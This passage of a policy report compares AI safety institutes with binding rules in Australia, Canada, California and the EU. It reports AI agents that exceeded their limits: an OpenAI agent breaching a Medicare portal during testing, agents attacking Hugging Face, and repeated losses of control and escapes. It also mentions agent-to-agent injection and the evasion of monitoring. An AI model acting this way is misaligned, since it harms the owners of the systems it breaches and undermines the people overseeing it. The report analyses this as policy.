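Other parliamentarians kept pressing the government. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, the latest of several private members' bills on AI. Such bills seldom become law without government support. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identifies ten gaps in Britain's defences against AI risks. They include the lack of mandatory incident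 reporting and of a power to stop a dangerous system. Another is the lack of statutory powers to access models, which Labour's bill would have provided.

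## Australia and Canada: safety institutes funded while AI laws were dropped

On 2 December 2025, Australia's Labor government dropped its plan for mandatory AI rules and, in the same document, confirmed 29.9 million Australian dollars (A$) for an AI Safety Institute. This comes closer than anything in Britain to the exchange critics describe. Less than a year later, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health portal, ministers reversed the policy and promised binding duties for frontier AI companies, but they hadn't published a bill by the end of November 2026. Canada's government funded its institute while its AI bill was still before Parliament, and the bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

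### The ten guardrails

In September 2024 Ed Husic, Australia's industry and science minister, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The government said in the proposal paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, that its consultations had shown the existing regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI.

The guardrails would have applied to both developers and deployers, the organisations that use AI (Chambers and Partners, 2024). *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) lists testing models, ensuring human oversight and letting people challenge automated decisions among the main duties. Others covered risk management, data quality, record keeping and telling people when they were dealing with AI. The guardrails were aimed mostly at uses such as hiring or lending, but the government also proposed to treat highly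 capable general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, because nobody can foresee all their uses. Frontier developers would therefore have had duties regardless of how their models were used.

Husic had not decided what legal form the guardrails would take. One option, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024), was a single Australian AI Act covering the whole economy. The others were to amend existing laws one by one or to pass a framework law that changed them together. Australia had proposed more than Britain had, but it had no bill, regulator or scale of penalties. In the meantime, companies could follow a voluntary standard that Husic published on the same day.

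Later that year, a Senate committee went further. After an eight-month inquiry, it called for an AI law that would explicitly define general-purpose models as high-risk and hold their developers to stricter testing and transparency requirements, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. The senators complained that the large technology companies had avoided their questions.

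### A new minister and advice to pause

Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his place in the cabinet and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. Husic kept arguing for a standalone AI law from the backbench. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended that ministers pause the guardrails until they had finished reviewing existing law for gaps. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort, for harms that existing laws could not be adapted to cover.

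Two weeks later a group of researchers published their own search for gaps, the AI Legislation Stress Test. It asked 64 experts from universities, law firms and AI companies to assess five threats from general-purpose AI, and most judged current laws inadequate for all five, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). The experts' top priority was models that give people dangerous capabilities, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They rated the consequences as severe, which the researchers defined as 200 to 1,000 Australian deaths a year or A$2 billion to A$20 billion in damage. Some 42% of the experts expected worse unless the government regulated effectively.

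Those numbers are guesses about events that haven't happened, and people campaigning for a law published them in a press release. The report's argument about responsibility is stronger and doesn't depend on the numbers. Greg Sadler, the lead author, accepted that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices and the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. But no regulator was in charge of a general-purpose model that might help somebody make a weapon. He compared making Australian businesses manage such risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags.

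### The National AI Plan

The government sided with the Productivity Commission and went beyond its advice. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) says Australia will build on its "robust existing legal and regulatory frameworks", although the same department had found fifteen months earlier that the system was unfit for AI's distinct risks. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) describes the result as a light-touch approach. Johnson's *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (2025) goes further than its headline, saying that Labor had "dumped" the guardrails and given business what it wanted.

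Ministers had a reasonable case. Much Australian law applies regardless of the technology a company uses, and a Treasury review had found that consumers have the same strong protections for AI products as for ordinary ones. Regulators could already enforce online safety codes against some AI services, and the government had made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. In its plan, the government promised specific laws for specific harms that existing law didn't cover. An existing agency with powers, staff and knowledge of its industry can often act sooner than a new regulator whose powers Parliament has yet to define.

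Ministers, however, decided that existing law was an adequate foundation before they had finished reviewing it. The Productivity Commission had wanted the guardrails to wait for those reviews, but when the plan came out, the government was still reviewing health care and copyright law and rewriting the Privacy Act.

Money was also a consideration, because ministers wanted stable conditions for investors. According to the national AI plan, companies had announced plans for Australian data centres that could exceed A$100 billion. In *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, the legal scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called the decision a "major reversal" and said that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's primary goal, which they considered economic. Weatherall had sat on the expert group that led the work on the guardrails,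 so she knew the proposal well and had some stake in it.

### Was the institute the replacement?

Under the plan, the institute would "monitor, test and share information on emerging AI capabilities, risks and harms". It would study "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms, which come from its use. Ministers and regulators would use its findings to keep laws up to date. The institute would also advise existing regulators on whether AI companies were complying with Australian law.

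The plan introduced the institute "to support this approach" of relying on existing law. The government thus offered existing laws as the main replacement for the guardrails, and the institute as the body that would make those laws work for AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise reported that Australia would build on existing laws rather than establish guardrails, "in part through the work of the safety institute". Goldenfein and her co-authors wrote that the government expected to manage any specific risks through minor legal changes, with the institute's help.

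The institute can also be seen as a precursor to later rules, because the plan said that safety research would inform "when and how to respond" to advanced AI.

The arrangement was weakest on risks that arise during development because, as in Britain, no existing regulator was responsible for a model that its developer was still training or testing. Sadler had objected to this gap in August, and the institute did not close it because it could only advise.

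The plan gave the institute no power to demand a model, inspect a company or impose a fine. But one supporter, Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, said it would play an important role in holding technology companies accountable and making sure they obeyed the law, according to the Canberra Daily.

The A$29.9 million (about US$19.5 million) was also modest, less than a quarter of what AISI, the British institute, spends in a year.

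### The institute in 2026

The government did set up the institute. In mid-2026 Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, told a conference in Sydney that the institute had started testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. In *AI Safety Forum*, Charlton named Kate Conroy as its head and Paul Salmon as its incoming lead on safety science, and said that the team included people who had worked at AISI and Google DeepMind. He did not say how many staff it had. In May the institute had signed agreements with its British and Canadian counterparts, and the British agreement provides for joint research and possible staff exchanges, according to the UK Government.

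Its first research project, with the nonprofit Gradient Institute, was on what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared the problem to city traffic, where roads can jam even when every driver follows the rules. One agent might negotiate a contract while another arranges the delivery. A malicious instruction planted in the first could spread to the second and then to others, and no single company could see the whole chain. The partners were developing a framework for analysing such risks. A second project, led by the national science agency CSIRO, is on how people can supervise and check capable AI systems at scale. Charlton expected its results later in the year.

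Charlton said the institute worked with regulators "without being a regulator itself". He defended relying on existing agencies by saying that it meant faster rules, not fewer. He also said that unaligned AI should be kept out of critical infrastructure, just as aircraft are not allowed to fly without a certificate of airworthiness, but the institute had no power to enforce this.

The government also scrapped the permanent expert advisory body it had promised as a successor to the temporary group that developed the guardrails. The institute could supply technical knowledge instead, but its staff work inside the industry department and are less free than outside experts to criticise a minister's policy in public.

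### The turn in July

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that his government would legislate Australian AI Standards after all. The New Daily (2026) reports that he said he was ending the case-by-case approach and promised a law by early 2027. Asked on television what had driven the switch, he replied that the country could let change happen without any control or regulation, or could shape it (Prime Minister of Australia's *Television interview*). In its *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case called the announcement a policy reversal and a sign that the government now thought AI needed purpose-built regulation.

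This was a return to binding rules, but mostly for problems other than frontier AI safety. The Prime Minister of Australia's release *AI in Australia's interests* said that large data centres would have to pay for new power supply, cover their own connection costs and save water, and that AI companies could not train on Australian creative work without the artist's control. It mentioned safety among the requirements companies would have to meet but described no duty to test frontier models.

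Ministers then promised a Digital Duty of Care in the Attorney-General's Department's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It would legally require AI companies to design their products for safety and deal with potential harm in advance. Ministers also planned to look at privacy, workplace safety and shops that use surveillance to set prices. None of these measures was written for AI models that had not yet been released.

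### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

By then an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into an Australian government website. On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an agent running on the model was searching for answers when it got past the access restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and reached non-public statistics. OpenAI said that it saw no personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). It emailed a generic address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later.

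The direct harm was small, as Albanese said, but the case tested both halves of the December plan, and neither did well. The government had not noticed the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that a senior OpenAI executive agreed it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. The institute had no right to examine an unreleased model or to hear about its failures. Existing law also seemed to be of little use afterwards. Officials set up a task force to check whether OpenAI had broken the law, but government sources thought it unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language report that cites Australia's ABC.

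Charlton had told his audience in Sydney that testers were discovering bad behaviour in models before anyone could encounter it in the real world. In this case the test itself caused the harm, so a rule that applies only when a product goes on sale would have come too late to prevent it.

Husic's guardrails may not have helped either. They were written mainly for AI in use, and notifying the government of an incident was not among the ten headings, though Parliament might have added such a duty when turning them into law. The breach shows a gap that the plan said the government was watching for, but it does not show that dropping the guardrails caused the harm.

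### The October hearing

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and apologised to a parliamentary committee on 6 October. Parliament had set up the committee in August, before the breach became public. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand the facts first, but had learned to do so even with partial information. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and its search for other incidents cost more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age. The agents had reached data on at least five Australian federal and state websites.

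Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. "The representatives of society need to make more decisions," Kwon said, so that the companies were not making all of them (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*). The companies acknowledged that they currently decided for themselves whether to tell anyone about a breach. They also had commercial reasons to be agreeable, since both had agreed to buy computing power from large Australian data centres that were still awaiting clearance. Still, a reporting duty adds little burden for a company that already intends to report, and it also binds competitors that don't.

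Six days after the hearing, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. It wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Australia has some bargaining power that Britain lacked when Anthropic withheld a model, because the companies want Australian land and electricity.

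### Binding duties for frontier companies

On 10 November Albanese announced that the AI Standards would include mandatory safety and security duties for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out what the companies would have to do:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
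- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the institute would carry out the independent assessments. In the December plan, the institute was there to support a decision not to pass new rules. Under the November proposal, it would do the technical work for an agency that can punish a company for refusing a test, so research and law would complement each other.

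The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. One was to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies whose models cause harm they took no reasonable steps to stop, according to Mayger (2026) in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*. Another was to consider time limits for reporting cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour.

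Ministers had not yet said how they would define a frontier AI company, what would count as a serious risk, what "rapidly" would mean or how large the fines would be. They also had not decided whether a company's own incident report could be used against it. The committee favoured limiting such use to encourage openness. Limits that were too broad would let a careless developer escape a penalty by reporting its own incident, so the committee suggested in its final report that regulators should still be free to investigate the incident independently and fine the company based on what they found.

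That report came out in late November with 46 recommendations, including more money for the institute. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the report's plan to give evaluators "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of safety institutes. Almost all frontier training happens abroad, so the plan would depend heavily on foreign institutes that have no legal right of access.

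The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate serious incidents. The institute gives ministers a start they wouldn't have had in 2024, and in that limited sense the research money helped prepare for a rule. But the institute's findings didn't prompt the rule. Ministers had returned to legislation in July, more because of power bills and copyright, and they added the frontier duties after a company reported its own agent.

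### Canada's order of events

The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm. A company that broke its duties could have faced a fine of up to C$10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Critics objected that the act left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 ministers proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose systems.

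In April 2024, while a parliamentary committee was still working on the bill, the government promised C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. In the same package, it set aside C$5.1 million for the office of the commissioner who would enforce the act. The government was planning to have both a law and an institute, so ministers can hardly have meant the C$50 million as a substitute for the act.

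The institute opened in November 2024. On 6 January 2025 the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced his resignation and the suspension of Parliament, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills, including the act. The act had already been stuck in committee for more than a year. That delay and the suspension are enough to explain its failure without the institute.

Canada's safety institute pays for academic research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and for projects on the government's own priorities, which the National Research Council runs. It also contributed to Britain's Alignment Project.

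After the April 2025 election, the new prime minister, Mark Carney, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. In June, Solomon said that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on AI's economic benefits, and that he would not bring back the old act wholesale. Unlike the bill's lapse, this was a choice, and it left the institute working without the law meant to accompany it. The act would have let a minister order a company to hand over records or submit to an audit. The institute has no such powers, so it has to rely on companies' cooperation and on what its partners abroad are willing to share.

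## California and the European Union: places that adopted binding rules

Canada ended up with a safety institute and no AI law. California has a frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, but no public laboratory to test the models. The European Union (EU) has placed legal duties on the same companies since August 2025 but spends little on safety research.

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed an AI bill and asked experts for a study instead, which came close to trading rules for research. The experts reported within nine months, and California then adopted a law weaker than the vetoed bill. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, Newsom asked for proposals that included much of what he had vetoed.

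### The veto of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required them to be able to turn such models off. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the bill would also have required outside safety audits.

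Several of the largest developers fought the bill. In August, Wiener followed advice from the industry and removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and a penalty for perjury, according to Bustamante in a legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly then passed the bill 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it 30 to 9.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He thought a law aimed only at large, expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener, in the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis", a study of where AI's capabilities were heading. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*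 (2024) reports that he was working on this with Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist, and other researchers and industry leaders.

This was a more direct exchange of rules for research than anything in Britain, since Newsom vetoed a finished bill and promoted research in the same announcement. But the research was a policy study, with no fund for technical work on safety. Newsom might also have vetoed the bill without any study, because developers opposed it and he was worried about innovation.

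Wiener replied that good evidence already supported the bill and that nobody could enforce the industry's own promises, which "rarely work out well for the public" (statement from Senator Scott Wiener). He said the veto meant that American policymakers placed no binding restrictions on companies trying to build an extremely powerful technology.

### The study and SB 53

The experts published a draft in March 2025 and, after public comment, a final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and case studies and includes no original tests. Inside Global Tech (2025) describes it as a set of principles for "evidence-based" legislation that balances safety and innovation. The group called its approach "trust but verify". Its main recommendations were transparency, reporting of harmful events and thresholds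 that lawmakers can adjust as the technology changes, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025).

Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, in the legislature. On 9 July, three weeks after the report, he expanded it into a transparency law for the largest AI companies and credited the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The Senate gave its final approval by 29 votes to 8 on 13 September (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, and called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*).

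A rule therefore followed the study quickly. Newsom had asked for the study after a bill had already passed both chambers, so he would have faced questions if nothing had come of it. Wiener also kept working on the subject and had a bill ready to amend.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and review it at least once a year. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limitations and the results of their safety assessments. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. National Law Review's *California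 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out these duties.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Developers send it to the attorney general | Large developers publish it |
| Outside audits | Mandatory | None |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to turn off models they control | No duty |
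| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Legal exposure | The attorney general could sue over harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million for each failure to publish or report, or false statement about compliance |

SB 53 requires companies to disclose more to the public than SB 1047 would have. Its reports on internal use are a useful addition because developers use their most capable models before anyone outside sees them. But although the policy was supposed to combine trust with verification, SB 53 leaves out the power to require independent checks of what companies write.

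The study doesn't explain this loss very well. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Employees who report dangers can sue an employer that retaliates, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

SB 53, which Newsom signed after the study, did not meet his own objection about size. It too applies only to very large models and would miss a smaller model that was just as dangerous. But publishing a document costs a developer much less than an audit or a lawsuit, so a badly placed threshold does less harm to the industry.

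### A year under SB 53

In early 2026, California's Office of Emergency Services had posted only contact details and had not yet released an official system for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

The first public dispute over the law came in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own published framework called for. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". A company that ignores its framework now risks a fine, whereas the Seoul signatories could break their promises without penalty. However, a company can lower that risk by writing a vaguer framework.

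The more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Another category, for a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, comes closer to fitting the attack. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a company deciding whether to report will tend to read that condition narrowly.

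SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included failures of control that raised the risk of serious harm even if no such harm followed. Wiener called choosing the narrower law a mistake. He has a strong case on reporting, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have stopped the attack. OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later, so it would not have known to use an off switch before then. An outside auditor might have noticed the weak monitoring beforehand.

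When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied mainly on older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, and seeks court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation of the competition law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its monitoring.

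OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A nuisance suit can lead to strong orders, but it begins after the harm, and a judge has to work out what a careful developer would have done, which a statute can specify in advance.

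### The dropped duties return

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a shutdown requirement and independent checks of the companies' frameworks. He had also signed two laws on outside auditors that year, though neither requires a developer to hire one. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

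The recommendations, which drew on advice from four outside experts, came out two months later. They would require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state would set minimum safety standards, whereas SB 53 lets companies write their own. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could also limit the use of AI to design AI.

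Auditors' independence is at risk in any system where companies pay their own inspectors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. To address this, the experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence.

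Newsom's AI safety recommendations were not yet binding at the end of November. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation when he took office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

It took California two years to return to the audits and shutdown powers that its legislature had approved in 2024. The delay had some benefits, since industry opposition to outside evaluation had weakened and the new plan is more careful about who chooses the auditor. But Newsom changed his mind only after a series of attacks by AI agents, although he had written in his veto that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

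New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies the same three elements in all of them: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois adopted its version as SB 315. Congress may still override all three state laws. If they stand, a developer that already complies in California will have most of the paperwork for the other two, which reduces the burden of complying with all three.

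### The EU's duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. Every provider (the company that puts a model on the EU market) must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

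Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add others. Under Article 55, the provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to look for weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
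- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

These duties are broad principles that leave unclear how much evaluation is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is more detailed. A company that signs agrees to analyse four risks for each model: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also report its findings to the AI Office when it releases the model and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

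Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 applies either way, so Meta must still comply and show by some other means that it does. The code resembles the Seoul commitments in content, with the important difference that a public authority can judge whether a company's work is good enough.

### The Commission's powers

The AI Office could not issue fines under these provisions for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until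 August 2027 to comply.

By October 2026 the Commission had used its power to request information, but there was no public sign of a fine. Two months is too short to call that weak enforcement, because an authority has to gather evidence and hear the company before penalising it. Information requests also have some force, because the Commission can fine a company for false or incomplete answers.

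The act is harder to apply to the experimental models in the summer's attacks. It is written for models that a company places on the EU market, and a provider could argue that it doesn't cover a model still in testing. California's rules are stronger on this point because they explicitly cover internal use.

The EU has also delayed a large part of the same act, but it left the duties for frontier models in place. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Industry had lobbied for more time, but the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, since the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were not ready. Better-funded work on measurement and testing might have made the delay harder to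 justify.

### What California and the EU spend

Neither government has matched its rules with a large research budget. In 2025 the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety, including weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and tools for evaluating agents. Britain's AISI spends several times that a year. The funding helps the AI Office, which needs its own tests to challenge those of a provider.

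The EU's general research programmes also fund work on trustworthy AI. The Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through them, but that figure covers every kind of AI, from medical imaging to robotics, and the Commission gives no separate total for safety. The €20 billion planned for computing centres is for a different purpose.

California offers even less. SB 53 set up a consortium to design CalCompute, a public cloud platform to expand "safe and equitable" AI research, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The platform would give researchers computing power for many subjects besides safety, and a design does not guarantee the money to build it. The experts who advised Newsom in 2026 proposed funding research through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. That would tie research funding to the rule, since more mandatory audits would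 mean more money for researchers.

Governments can both adopt binding rules and fund safety research, but so far the places that have gone furthest on one have lagged on the other. California has lagged on funding, so it relies on nonprofits and the AI companies themselves for most of the expertise its law requires.

### Information that a grant could not buy

Supporters of California's approach see the law itself as a way to do research. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer (lead writer), Marta Ziosi and others, says that governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It argues that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can guide later laws. Singer and another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had helped write the 2025 report behind the law, so they were partly assessing their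 own idea. *Trust but Verify* accepts that the state still needs better evaluators and fuller information on serious incidents.

Companies were already publishing much of this information before the laws passed. Most of the big developers had released safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, and many published test results with new models. The laws make it harder for them to stop publishing. British lawmakers could only write an open letter about Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a large developer that released a frontier model in California today without the required report could face a civil penalty.

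The EU's summaries of training content and California's quarterly risk summaries more clearly result from law. A well-funded university team could test a released model for years and learn nothing reliable about how its developer uses an unreleased one internally. But most of this new information goes to officials in confidence, so independent scientists can't check it or build on it.

The most striking disclosure so far came from an investigation that Bonta's office opened in September 2026. On September 30, the office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information that no grant would have entitled researchers to make. According to the complaint, OpenAI then admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Different ways of counting could explain some of the gap, and OpenAI has yet to answer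 the allegation in court.

A right to request information also has limits. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents companies report under SB 53. The law doesn't require companies to report most escapes in which nobody gets hurt, so the first summary could include few or none of OpenAI's 80 incidents.

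## US climate policy after 2001: technology funding in place of emission limits

The AI cases are at most a few years old, too recent to compare what research money achieved with what a rule would have achieved. Climate policy has a longer record. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected limits on carbon dioxide and offered technology programmes instead. Economists who then studied such programmes found that research funding works well alongside a limit on emissions but poorly without one, though they did not try to model a technological breakthrough.

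### What Bush rejected and what he offered

During the 2000 campaign, Bush promised to make power plants cut their carbon dioxide emissions. He withdrew the promise in March 2001, in a letter to four Republican senators. He wrote that a limit would push power companies from coal to gas and raise electricity prices, and that scientists still knew too little about the causes of climate change and the solutions to it. He also used the letter to oppose the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty with binding emission targets for industrialised countries, arguing that it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would harm the American economy.

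The Kyoto Protocol already had little chance of ratification, because the Senate had voted 95 to 0 in 1997 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries. The limit on power plant emissions was more likely, but it was only a campaign promise, much like Labour's manifesto pledge on AI in Britain.

In June 2001 Bush announced a National Climate Change Technology Initiative to strengthen and coordinate federal research. In February 2002 he set a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18% in ten years. Total emissions could still rise under that goal if the economy grew fast enough.

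Little of the research money was new. The administration asked for about $1.3 billion for climate technology research in fiscal 2004, compared with $1.4 billion in 2002, according to *A Tale of Two Market Failures* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2004). About 40% was for energy conservation and a third for renewable energy. The administration also wanted to spend a similar sum to encourage the use of cleaner technology, mainly through tax credits and grants to states. That sum included $288 million in new tax incentives.

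Two projects got most of the attention. The first was the Hydrogen Fuel Initiative, for which Bush proposed $1.2 billion in January 2003 to develop cars powered by fuel cells, which make electricity from hydrogen. He hoped that the first car driven by a child born that year could run on hydrogen. Researchers made fuel cells cheaper, but in 2009 the next administration tried to end most of the work on cars because it expected other technologies to cut emissions sooner. Congress restored much of the money. By the time those children could drive, Americans were buying only a few thousand hydrogen cars a year, nearly all in California.

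FutureGen, which the administration announced a month later, was to be a $1 billion coal plant, funded jointly by government and industry, that would capture its carbon dioxide and store it underground. The Department of Energy pulled out in January 2008, after the estimated cost had risen to about $1.8 billion. The Obama administration revived the project in a different form but withdrew federal support in 2015, and the plant was never built.

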